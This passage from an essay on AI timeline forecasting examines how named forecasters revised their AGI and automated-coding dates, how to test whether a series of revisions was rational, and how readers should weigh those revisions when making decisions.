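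Comparing forecasters in this way has limits, because they can all miss the same thing. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Their forecasts were better, but they had an obvious interest in making them, so ignoring them may have been reasonable in 2025 even though it led to worse forecasts.

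A redefinition can change a forecast date even if nobody has learned anything about the world. METR's switch to a new set of tasks raised Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 48 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The model was the same, but the difference equals about 18 days of progress at a doubling time of 118 days. The AI Futures Project's switch from SC to AC is a larger example. To check whether a belief changed, one can ask what date the author would have given for the new milestone when making the old forecast. If that date matches the new forecast, the revision reflects neither an error nor new evidence.

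### How the authors described their changes

| Revision | The authors' description | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2022 | "a catalog of fairly gradual changes to my thinking" | Mostly rethinking that needed few new facts; the hardware correction was mostly an error |
| Reply to titotal, June 2025 | "a few mistakes and communication issues" | Error, larger than the wording suggests |
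| New AI Futures Project model, December 2025 | better modelling, more than new evidence | Mostly error, with some new evidence |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | "Correcting common misunderstandings" | No new forecast; mistakes by journalists, helped by unclear presentation |
| Cotra, March 2026 | "should have been higher to begin with" | Roughly half error and half new evidence or argument |
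| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | "updating in both directions" | Mostly new evidence, with some reanalysis of old data |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "hypotheses for why the AI Futures Model was wrong" | Mostly new evidence; the model's soundness is unresolved |

Cotra's 2022 description is accurate about most of her changes, but it plays down an apparent error in the price of computation. She labeled that change a "one-time upward adjustment" in the heading and acknowledged only in the text below it that her original figure seems to have been an underestimate.

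Lifland's first reply to titotal named the errors openly and misjudged only their size, which he couldn't have known until someone reran the model.

"Better modelling", the explanation for the December 2025 dates, is accurate but sounds more like progress than the repair of mistakes. Some of the work fixed mistakes, such as the neglect of diminishing returns, and some added detail, such as the computing power that experiments need. By the test, even leaving out that computing power counts as an error, since the point had been public since 2022.

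The January 2026 heading was fair, since reporters had made real mistakes. The wording of the note on the AI 2027 page, which Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had added "to prevent misunderstandings", was also fair. But both phrases put the fault with readers, and the group's own corrections appear in the January history as half of a one-line reason for Lifland's July 2025 forecast.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, was more candid about method. It said that relying on time horizons alone had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over the trend's shape that titotal had made plain more than a year earlier. Less than three months before the result that was unexpected under its model, the group also said it now felt "somewhat more confident". In November the group went further than the test supports by listing candidates for "where we went wrong" before it had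 established that it could have done better.

Two forecasters can fairly describe the same evidence differently. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. A month later Cotra listed similar results as cases of surprisingly fast progress. Lifland had made forecasts that were too low, while Cotra hadn't followed individual benchmarks and said she would have deferred to forecasters.

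In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explained which developments had made him expect faster progress in 2026, then separately described "a key place where I was wrong". Tadepalli's change of mind about METR's findings is harder to classify as an error or a response to new evidence, because Tadepalli attributed it to "time to reflect and new evidence" without saying how much each had contributed.

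### Incentives to change too little or too much

A large revision can hurt an author's reputation. In 2022 Cotra wrote that she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because the further she moved from her original view, the more readers would doubt that she had been reasonable to hold it. She suspected that keeping some hope that the old view was right might also be better for her standing.

The people around her, however, pushed her toward shorter timelines. Most of her social circle already had a gut feeling that timelines were short, and short timelines helped to justify their decision to build careers around AI risk. Her own choices since 2020 also looked better under her new forecast than under her old one. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought almost everyone outside the circle, including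 economists and machine learning researchers, would have said they were too short. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moved fast, and she noted that slow worlds are harder to picture and less gripping.

She didn't know how to correct for any of this, and the net effect isn't obvious. A ten-year move could have been too small because of her reputation or too large because of her friends. Lifland did try to correct for bias. Until 2021, he generally discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are selected for believing in them. The bias may well have existed, but correcting for it made his forecast worse by helping to keep his median at 2060, which now looks far too late.

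Incentives also affect how authors present a forecast they aren't revising. In June 2025, a commenter suggested that the AI 2027 timelines model needed a disclaimer about its guesswork. Lifland agreed that readers could get the wrong impression, but he hesitated because a disclaimer might lead some of them to dismiss a model he thought was informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning in favour of the choice he had already made. He also admitted that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat to fit his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to.

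### Updates and mistakes

One view is that forecasters use the word "update" to hide their mistakes, since it suggests that the world changed and the author responded. The fixes to the old time-horizon model moved its median 27 months later, and a reader who heard only that the authors had updated could easily conclude that AI progress had slowed by about that much. The word also hides problems with the author's methods. A reader who knows that the authors hadn't checked the old model against past years can ask whether they have checked the next one.

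Calling every change an error, on the other hand, could discourage people from publishing forecasts. If a forecaster gives something a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, and a forecaster who is blamed each time will learn to be vague. Some people are already reluctant to give numbers. A commenter who criticised the shape of Cotra's 2022 forecast, and had a somewhat earlier median, declined to give exact figures, saying they lacked the "knowledge, courage, or epistemic virtue". Cotra could find her January mistake only because she had published a median, two percentiles and a date, rather than just predicting rapid progress in 2026.

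A single revision can include both a corrected error and a response to new evidence. Cotra's March footnotes, for example, separate the figure she could have reached in January from what she learned in February. "Mistake" is the right word when the better number was already in print and the author gave no reason for passing over it, and using the word does little harm to honest forecasters. "Update" is fairer when the author considered the alternative and explained why they rejected it, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

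## Checking whether a series of revisions looks rational

A forecaster can have a good reason for every revision and still have a bad habit, such as absorbing new evidence too slowly, that shows only across several forecasts. Probability theory limits how a rational person's beliefs can change on average, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This limit is hard to apply to AI timelines, mainly because forecasters usually publish median dates instead of probabilities.

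### The rule for probabilities

The probability that a rational forecaster gives a claim today equals the average of the probabilities they might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. The proof takes one line. If A is the claim and E is evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E),

and the right-hand side is the forecaster's expected probability after finding out about E.

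Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 40%. They think there is a 25% chance that next month's test results will be strong enough to raise this estimate to 55%. Weaker results must then lower it to 35%, because 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 35 = 40.

The rule is that the average change should be zero. The direction of the next revision can still be predictable, although people often take the rule to mean otherwise. In this example, the probability will fall three times out of four, but the average change is zero because the likely small fall and the unlikely larger rise cancel out. If an observer can predict an average change other than zero, the forecaster has left some available information unused.

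The rule applies only when the claim being forecast stays the same, so it doesn't cover a change of milestone or of conditions, such as the AI Futures Project's decision in August 2026 to assume development at full speed. It also doesn't cover median dates, because a median is not an average.

### What time alone does to a median

At the start of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't already arrived. For simplicity, we treat every arrival as happening at the end of its year. During 2026, the forecaster learns only whether AGI arrived.

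| | Start of 2026 | A year later, no AGI (90% chance) | A year later, AGI (10% chance) | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | 52% | 47% | 100% | 52% |
| Mean date | end of 2035 | end of 2036 | end of 2026 | end of 2035 |
| Median date | end of 2032 | end of 2033 | end of 2026 | April 2033 |

The probability and the mean date follow the rule, but the median date moves later on average. In the nine cases out of ten where AGI doesn't arrive, the median moves one year later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

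If the yearly chance of AGI isn't constant, each year that passes without AGI moves the median later by a number of years roughly equal to the current yearly chance divided by the yearly chance around the median date. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving this year, but would have a 20% yearly chance around the median date if it hadn't arrived by then, should move the median later by only about three months a year.

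Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, nine months passing without AGI would move the median nine months later, leaving about 1.7 years to explain. The effect was probably smaller, because few people expected AGI during 2025, so the yearly chance was lower then than around 2028. Most of the shift therefore came from changes in his view.

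When a forecast moves earlier, the forecaster's view has changed by more than the shift in dates, because the forecast would otherwise have moved later as time passed. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding (AC) moved two years earlier between January and August 2026. If the yearly chance of AC were constant, his median would have moved more than half a year later over that period, so his view may have changed by over two and a half years. Cotra's forecast moved ten years earlier in 2022, two years after her report, so by the same reasoning her view could have changed by up to twelve years.

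The passage of time can shift a forecast much more once its median date has passed. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030 and his 90th percentile was October 2070. If AC hasn't arrived by January 2030 and he has learned nothing else, his new median will be his old 75th percentile, which could be many years later. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was April 2030, so the same kind of update would move his median by less than two and a half years.

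A long tail of late dates can also make a forecaster less certain over time. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for AC. One of the authors replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if AC began to look further away, because probability would spread over more of the later years.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

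The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; journal version 2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in their uncertainty. Someone who keeps making large revisions should therefore be learning a lot and end up more certain.

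When a probability changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). By the rule, q equals p on average, so this difference is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to zero, and the movement is 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

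Now take an invented forecaster who gives AGI by some fixed year a 50% chance, then 30%, then 50% again, then 80%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Movement is almost twice the fall in uncertainty, which may be a sign of overreaction. But all of the excess comes from the move back from 30% to 50%. The test in effect measures how often a forecaster moves back towards 50%, and a single such move may have been the right response to the evidence.

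A single series of revisions rarely proves anything about whether the forecaster is rational. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of showing movement above 2.69, and they believe the true limit is nearer 1.31. A change of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so it would take 33 such changes to pass even the lower figure. They advise against the version of the test that pools many forecasts unless total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 such changes. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra have published far fewer revisions than that.

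A single series can't show that a forecaster moved too little, either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he never makes one, a rational observer's confidence rises from 50% to 100% in daily steps so small that their squares, which is how the paper measures movement, add up to almost nothing. A steady drift in one direction can therefore be rational.

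A single revision reveals little, because whether it passes the test can depend on the year one picks. In 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. That is a movement of 0.04, but her uncertainty rose by 0.10, which looks like excess movement. In the same revision, she raised her probability for 2050 from 50% to 60%. Here the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.01, and the two are equal for any change that starts at 50%.

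The formula is more useful for estimating how often a forecaster should expect to change their mind. Starting from 50%, the expected movement before the answer is known is 0.25, which amounts to about six changes of 20 points or 2,500 changes of one point. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives the same figure of 2,500 for someone estimating whether humanity will survive AI. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that person would make four or five one-point changes a week, though in practice a few large changes would replace many of the small ones. Someone who publishes a new probability every quarter for ten years should expect it to change by around eight points each time.

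None of this works for a series of median dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that even a series of averages can't be tested if the forecaster reports nothing else. An estimate that swings repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 would be strange if the answer had to be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Similarly, a three-year shift in an AGI forecast could be large or small depending on how widely the forecaster had spread the probability. To run the test, readers would need to know how the forecaster's whole distribution had changed over time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update asked for a chart showing this for the authors' forecasts, or even just a list of the values.

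### The record since 2018

The AI Futures Project has traced its two main forecasters' AGI medians back several years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
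| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row is calculated from the AI Futures Project's statement that its AGI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Both men moved their AC forecasts earlier again in August, and in November they forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

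The early entries are less reliable than the later ones. Kokotajlo didn't publish a median in 2018 or early 2020. He gave a 30% chance and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group roughly estimated the medians those figures might imply. In November 2020, he gave 2030 as the date for a "point of no return", which need not be the arrival of AGI. Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI. Part of each man's overall shift towards earlier dates may therefore come from comparing different milestones.

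Kokotajlo's median fell by about 40 years between 2018 and November 2020, and since then it has moved only between 2027 and the end of 2030. He may have started with a rough guess, studied the question closely and settled on a view. He could equally have become attached to a view, and the dates alone don't show which happened.

Even the period when his median didn't change is ambiguous. He kept it at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time remaining fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. If he thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, his median should have moved to 2029, and keeping it at 2027 would have meant that he now expected faster progress than before. But if he thought of AGI as the end of a process that was on schedule and unlikely to finish early, he was right to keep the date the same.

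The later swing also made little net difference to how far away Kokotajlo thought AGI was. Between April 2025 and April 2026, his median moved from 2028 to about mid-2029, so it was still a little over three years away. A forecaster who gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year would also have moved their median about a year later. Someone who read only those two forecasts would have no reason to think that Kokotajlo had changed his mind, though he had done so twice in between.

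His changes tend to come in runs. Counting the AC and research forecasts from August and November 2026, his dates moved earlier four times, later four times and then earlier three times. Eight of the ten changes that followed another went in the same direction as the one before, which would happen about one time in eighteen with a fair coin. But the coin is a poor comparison because the passage of time contributed to all four moves to later dates, and three of those four came within five months and may be reports of one gradual change.

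In December 2025, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that his next update would be towards earlier dates, which is better evidence of slow updating. The passage of time can't explain that prediction, because time passing without transformative AI moves a median later. He probably hadn't yet given all his evidence its full weight. Forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should usually make some of that revision immediately.

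Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in all, before it moved later. A run this long suggests that he may have underreacted to each piece of news. The rule also gives a rough idea of how surprising the whole change was. In 2021 he gave transformative AI by 2036 slightly more than a 10% chance, and by January 2026 he gave AGI by 2036 more than a 50% chance. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% at most a fifth of the time, because otherwise the average of their later forecasts would be above 10%. A one in five event isn't rare enough to show a fault, especially since readers take more interest in forecasters who have changed their minds a lot.

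A long run of revisions in the same direction also looks more predictable afterwards than it was at the time. If AGI arrives early, most of the evidence before it will have pointed that way, and even a perfect forecaster will have moved mostly towards earlier dates. To call Lifland's run irrational, one would need to show that he could have expected the next surprise to go the same way as the last.

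Cotra's record is even shorter. Her revisions in 2022 and March 2026 were both towards faster progress, but two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance, and the two forecasts were about different things.

The three records aren't independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and take account of each other's opinions, and Lifland thinks Cotra's 2022 revision may have contributed to his move to 2038. All three reacted to many of the same AI systems. If language models improved unexpectedly fast after 2020, that one surprise appears in all three records and shouldn't be counted as three pieces of evidence about how forecasters update.

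### Research on how people revise forecasts

Larger collections of forecasts are more informative. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed that a good forecast should already reflect all the information in its past revisions, so each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. In 50 of his 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, revisions tended to continue in the direction of earlier ones. Professional forecasters were adjusting to news gradually when they should have adjusted at once, which makes it more plausible that Lifland's long run included some underreaction.

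The best evidence on individual forecasters comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 participants who answered questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. There were 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less, and participants could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers measured each person's revision habits on a random half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so that they didn't judge both on the same answers.

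They used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.5.

| Habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

"Frequent" is relative here. The average participant made one forecast per question and changed it once, by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2%, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average.

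Small changes mostly reflected skill rather than causing it. People who made them had better first forecasts and so had less to correct. People who made frequent updates started no better than anyone else but finished better. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. Someone forecasting AI therefore wouldn't become more accurate just by publishing smaller revisions.

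The simulation suggests slight underreaction, but the movement test suggests the opposite. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to data from the same tournament, covering nearly 300 events and more than 3,000 forecasters, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Both results can be true because, in their analysis, people who give too little weight to what they already believe change their minds too much and still end up less certain than they should be. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer another explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone with this tendency who forecasts AI would overreact to one impressive model and underreact to a trend that had lasted for years.

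It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI timelines. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that updating habits could help identify good forecasters on questions that take a long time to settle, such as those about disruptive technologies. But they warn that their results may not hold where single events cause large shifts, as in sport or drug trials. AI may be such a field, since one METR report led the AI 2027 authors to bring their forecasts forward by a year or more. A large revision to an AI forecast may therefore be a correct response to important news.

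Tournament participants also got scores that could show them whether they were updating too much or too little, but nobody has yet received a score for an AGI median. Skill on short-range questions about world events hasn't transferred well to forecasting AI so far, since superforecasters were among those who underestimated recent AI progress most, according to Todd. Short-range questions about AI are more relevant. Cotra's yearly forecasts of time horizons are a good example because they resolve within twelve months, but they don't cover the question long-range forecasters disagree on most, which is how long a time horizon AI would need to do the work of a company's engineers.

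## How much a revised forecast should move a reader

When an author revises a forecast, a reader should usually change their own view by less than the author did. Part of the revision may come from a new definition, part from evidence the reader already had, and part from corrections to a calculation the reader never relied on.

### Sorting the author's reasons

Weighing a revision takes little technical expertise, because authors usually list their reasons and the reader only has to sort them.

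1. Ignore any movement that comes from a new milestone, statistic or condition, or from comparing two different people's forecasts.
2. Give new data its own weight, leaving out whatever the reader had already taken into account.
3. Undo a corrected mistake only as far as the reader's own view depended on it.
4. Widen the range of plausible dates, in both directions, if the structure of the model proved wrong.
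5. Count each piece of evidence once, however many forecasters cite it.

Two readers of the same revision can therefore be right to respond very differently. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put a superhuman coder five years later than one version of the old model had. New data clearly accounted for only 0.6 of those years, and may have accounted for as many as two. Someone who had adopted the old model's date of January 2027 and accepts the new model should move by the full five years. Someone who had settled on 2032 for other reasons has only the new data to consider, and may have considered it already if they follow METR's results.

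A reader can widen the range most easily by working with probabilities. Suppose a revised forecast gives AGI a 2% chance by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2035, while the reader's earlier figures were 8% and 40%. The reader thinks there is a one in four chance that the new model's structure is also wrong, in which case they would return to their earlier figures. Their new probabilities are then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5% by the end of 2027 and 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70% by the end of 2035. This makes AGI more likely than in the revised forecast both before the end of 2027 and after 2035.

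### How authors discount their own models

Forecasters make similar allowances for their own work. In April 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave December 2028 for SC, but his own median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, he allowed for the possibility that the model rested on confused thinking, used a poor framework or left out important factors, and he gave some weight to other methods that produced later dates. His adjustment lengthened the forecast wait by about two fifths, from 44 months to 63.

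By August 2026 he was glad he had done this. He wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that 2030 now looked closer to the truth than the model's date. He discounted the newer, better-tested model less.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is harder to build than SC, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the old model's date was too late and Lifland's adjustment increased the error. An undiscovered mistake can make a model too slow, as Cotra's 2020 model was, as easily as too fast, so a later date is not necessarily the cautious choice.

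The August model gave automated coding (AC) a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His cuts only moved probability towards later dates, although he had noticed both reasons to expect AC later and reasons to expect it sooner, including higher spending on AI than the model assumed. A reader who can't tell which way a model is wrong should add some probability to earlier dates as well as later ones.

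A reader can borrow the principle of allowing more for error in a new, untested model than in one that critics have already examined. But this allowance applies to the model's output. Lifland's forecast of 2030 already includes it, so a reader who adds another year and a half for model error counts the same doubt twice.

### Three forecasters and one report

Evidence multiplies a person's odds. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, then reads a new report and moves to 50%, the report has multiplied their odds by 9, from 1/9 to 1. A reader who starts at 20%, hasn't seen the evidence before and interprets it the same way should also multiply their odds by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a chance of about 69%.

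If two more forecasters read the report and make the same revision, the evidence still justifies multiplying the odds by 9 only once, because all three revisions rest on the same report. A reader who treated them as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 9 three times, or by 729, and end up at over 99%.

| How the reader treats the report | Reader's new chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% |
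| Half trusts it | about 45% |
| Trusts it fully and counts it once | about 69% |
| Counts it once for each forecaster | over 99% |

Half trusting the report here means thinking there is a 50% chance that it is sound and a 50% chance it is worthless. The reader's new figure is then halfway between 69% and 20%, or about 45%.

The other two forecasters still matter, because they may have looked for flaws in the report and found none. If that raises the reader's trust in the report from a half to three quarters, the reader should move to about 57%. But no number of endorsements can take the reader past 69% without separate evidence. If one of the forecasters also had a private test result that doubled the odds, a reader who fully trusted both the report and the result would reach 82%.

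### How forecasters influence one another

These forecasters often talk to one another. Other people's views contributed to Lifland's revision in mid-2024 and to two of Kokotajlo's in 2025. Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift in August 2026 also drew on Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, including a private estimate by Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion.

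Forecasters should listen to people who know things they don't, but doing so makes their agreement less informative. In August 2025 Greenblatt cut his chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, which multiplied his odds by about 0.53. He had thought it plausible that AI would have an eight-hour time horizon by that August, but METR's measurements showed progress only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 the day after they talked. A reader who started at 40% and fully accepted Greenblatt's reasoning would go to 26%. Applying the same factor again for Kokotajlo's revision would take the reader to 16%, with no further evidence to justify it.

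Greenblatt's other figure shows that the same evidence can carry different weight for different dates. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, which multiplies the odds by 0.82. Progress in 2025 had been too slow to support the earliest dates, but its steadiness made him more willing to extend the trend over a longer period. A reader who cares about 2033 should use the smaller change.

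Forecasters can also disagree when they have the same evidence. Greenblatt thought there was a 10% or 15% chance that time horizons would soon grow at twice the pace he expected, and Kokotajlo thought it was about 35%. Both knew METR's data, so the gap mostly shows how much the data leave to judgement. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's authors worked from the same assessment of Anthropic, yet their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

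That assessment, which METR published on 5 November, is the clearest recent case of shared evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions two weeks later. Besides the AI Futures Project's reaction, these included Paul Christiano's new view that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Much of the evidence behind these forecasts was the same report about one company, but someone who saw them all within a fortnight could easily have thought it came from many sources.

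Some readers had also already seen part of METR's evidence. Mowshowitz thought many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. For a reader who already believed the companies, METR's assessment mainly confirmed what they had said, so it should have moved that reader much less than one who had dismissed their statements as marketing.

### Forecasters who took other routes

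A revision is more informative when it comes from someone who uses different evidence or interprets the evidence differently. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ mainly in their interpretation. Epoch AI explains that they disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. High scores may therefore change Lifland's forecast a lot but Erdil's very little. If Erdil predicted an earlier date, a reader would have reason to think that something other than benchmark scores had changed.

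Short-term accuracy doesn't yet show which forecasters to follow. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had forecast AI developments for 2025, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those with earlier dates predicted higher benchmark scores but were no more accurate overall than those with later dates. The median forecast for the RE-Bench benchmark was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. The same group expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the result was about $30 billion. The revenue result is more informative for a reader who distrusts benchmarks, because customers were paying for the work AI did for them.

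Tests of AI in ordinary businesses are even further from the data in the AI Futures Project's model. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) describes how the company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI hired staff and arranged electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Wiblin considered AI's continued trouble with messy work perhaps his only major reason that year to expect AGI later.

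Two businesses are a small sample, and many human owners lose money too. Their results are weak evidence about when AI will automate coding, which gives much clearer feedback than running a café. They are more relevant to when AI will be able to do every kind of job. The rest of Wiblin's review relies heavily on METR, Epoch AI and figures from Anthropic, so it shares much of its evidence with the AI Futures Project. A reader should count only the evidence the two don't share as separate.

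Wiblin also warned that the mood about AI had swung up and down since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. Earlier in the year he had prepared an episode explaining why experts' timelines were getting longer, but by the time he released it, the timelines were getting shorter again.

A source with a consistent bias can still be useful. Todd found that over the past 18 months, a reader who took "six months" from an AI company leader to mean six to eighteen months would have done well, though 18 months is a short record.

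### What to do with a fallible forecast

People who agree about a forecast's faults can still disagree about how to use it. Two invented decisions help to compare their views.

In the first case, a student who wants to work on AI policy can either take a job now or spend four years on a doctorate. Suppose a year of work in the job is worth one unit, a year of work after the doctorate is worth two, and the work counts only until AI transforms the world. If that happens in exactly eight years, both options are worth eight units. The job is better if it happens sooner, and the doctorate if later.

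The other decision is whether a government should make AI companies report serious accidents. Such a rule is cheap and would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2040.

The student also has to choose a milestone. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends the point when AI dramatically changes civilisation, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable. People usually want their plans to produce results before then, because the upheaval would probably disrupt anything later. A forecast of automated coding is only indirect evidence about that date.

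#### Cotra: a large revision may change little

Cotra found in 2022 that moving her median by ten years made little practical difference to her own choices or to her foundation's grants.

The student's case shows why this can be reasonable. If we treat each median as a certain date, Cotra's revision moved transformative AI from 28 years away to 18. Both are far beyond the eight-year line, so the student would have chosen the doctorate either way. Lifland's AGI median moved by only a year and a half between January and April 2026, but it went from nine years away to a little over seven, which would have changed the student's choice. The accident-reporting rule was worth having under all four dates.

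Cotra's experience is a good reason to work out which dates would change a decision before worrying about the forecast. It doesn't show that timelines rarely matter, because her 2022 dates left most careers enough time to produce results, whereas many current forecasts fall close to dates that would change a decision.

#### Alexander: small updates are still worth making

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends treating fallible forecasts as "small updates" that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He argues that people who reject them often mistakenly reason that because a model might be wrong, life will carry on as normal. The model could also be wrong because events move faster than it predicts.

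To use a small update, the student needs probabilities instead of a single date. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI transforms the world in three years and a 40% chance that it takes fifteen. The job is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.8 units on average. The doctorate is worth nothing in the short scenario and 22 units in the long one, or 8.8 on average, so it is the better choice even though the median is three years away. *Enough about AI timelines* criticises people who assume that work finished after the median date won't count.

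The student should switch to the job only if the chance of the short scenario rises above 70%. A five-point update changes the decision if it goes from 68% to 73%, but not if it goes from 60% to 65%. Alexander's advice therefore matters most to people who are already close to switching. The government can introduce its reporting rule without making the update.

The result also depends on how much the work matters in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably accomplish most if AI research is fully automated within two to ten years, and that direct work does best towards the short end of that range and money towards the long end. If each year of the student's work counts double in the short scenario, the job is worth 9.6 units and beats the doctorate at 60%. A student who ignores this difference could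 choose badly even after spending months refining the date.

#### titotal: fragile models shouldn't guide major decisions

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to people making life decisions because of such models. The 27-month correction to AI 2027's time-horizon method gives this view strong support, since a student who had given up a doctorate because of the original date would have acted partly on a programming bug. titotal prefers plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty", and the reporting rule is a good example of one.

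The student may have no such plan. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, agrees with the AI 2027 authors that carrying on as normal is also a bet, and adds that in policy work the best choices for short and long timelines can be completely different. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might go straight into state government, while someone who expects it in thirty might build up expertise in industry first. A compromise between the two could turn out badly in either case.

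The reply is right that the student can't avoid relying on some forecast, but it doesn't follow that the student should rely on this one. How hard the choice would be to reverse matters more. A shaky forecast can justify a choice that is easy to undo, but a choice that is hard to undo needs much better evidence. The essay argues that a talented undergraduate who leaves university to work for an AI safety nonprofit will be fine if AGI comes late, which seems fair. It also considers delaying a family for a few years a reasonable hedge, but some people who delay can't make up the time.

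#### Tadepalli: people are updating too quickly

Tadepalli's change of mind is itself some evidence for his view. It came 17 days after METR published its findings, so anyone who made an irreversible decision in the first week would have acted before a careful supporter had finished thinking.

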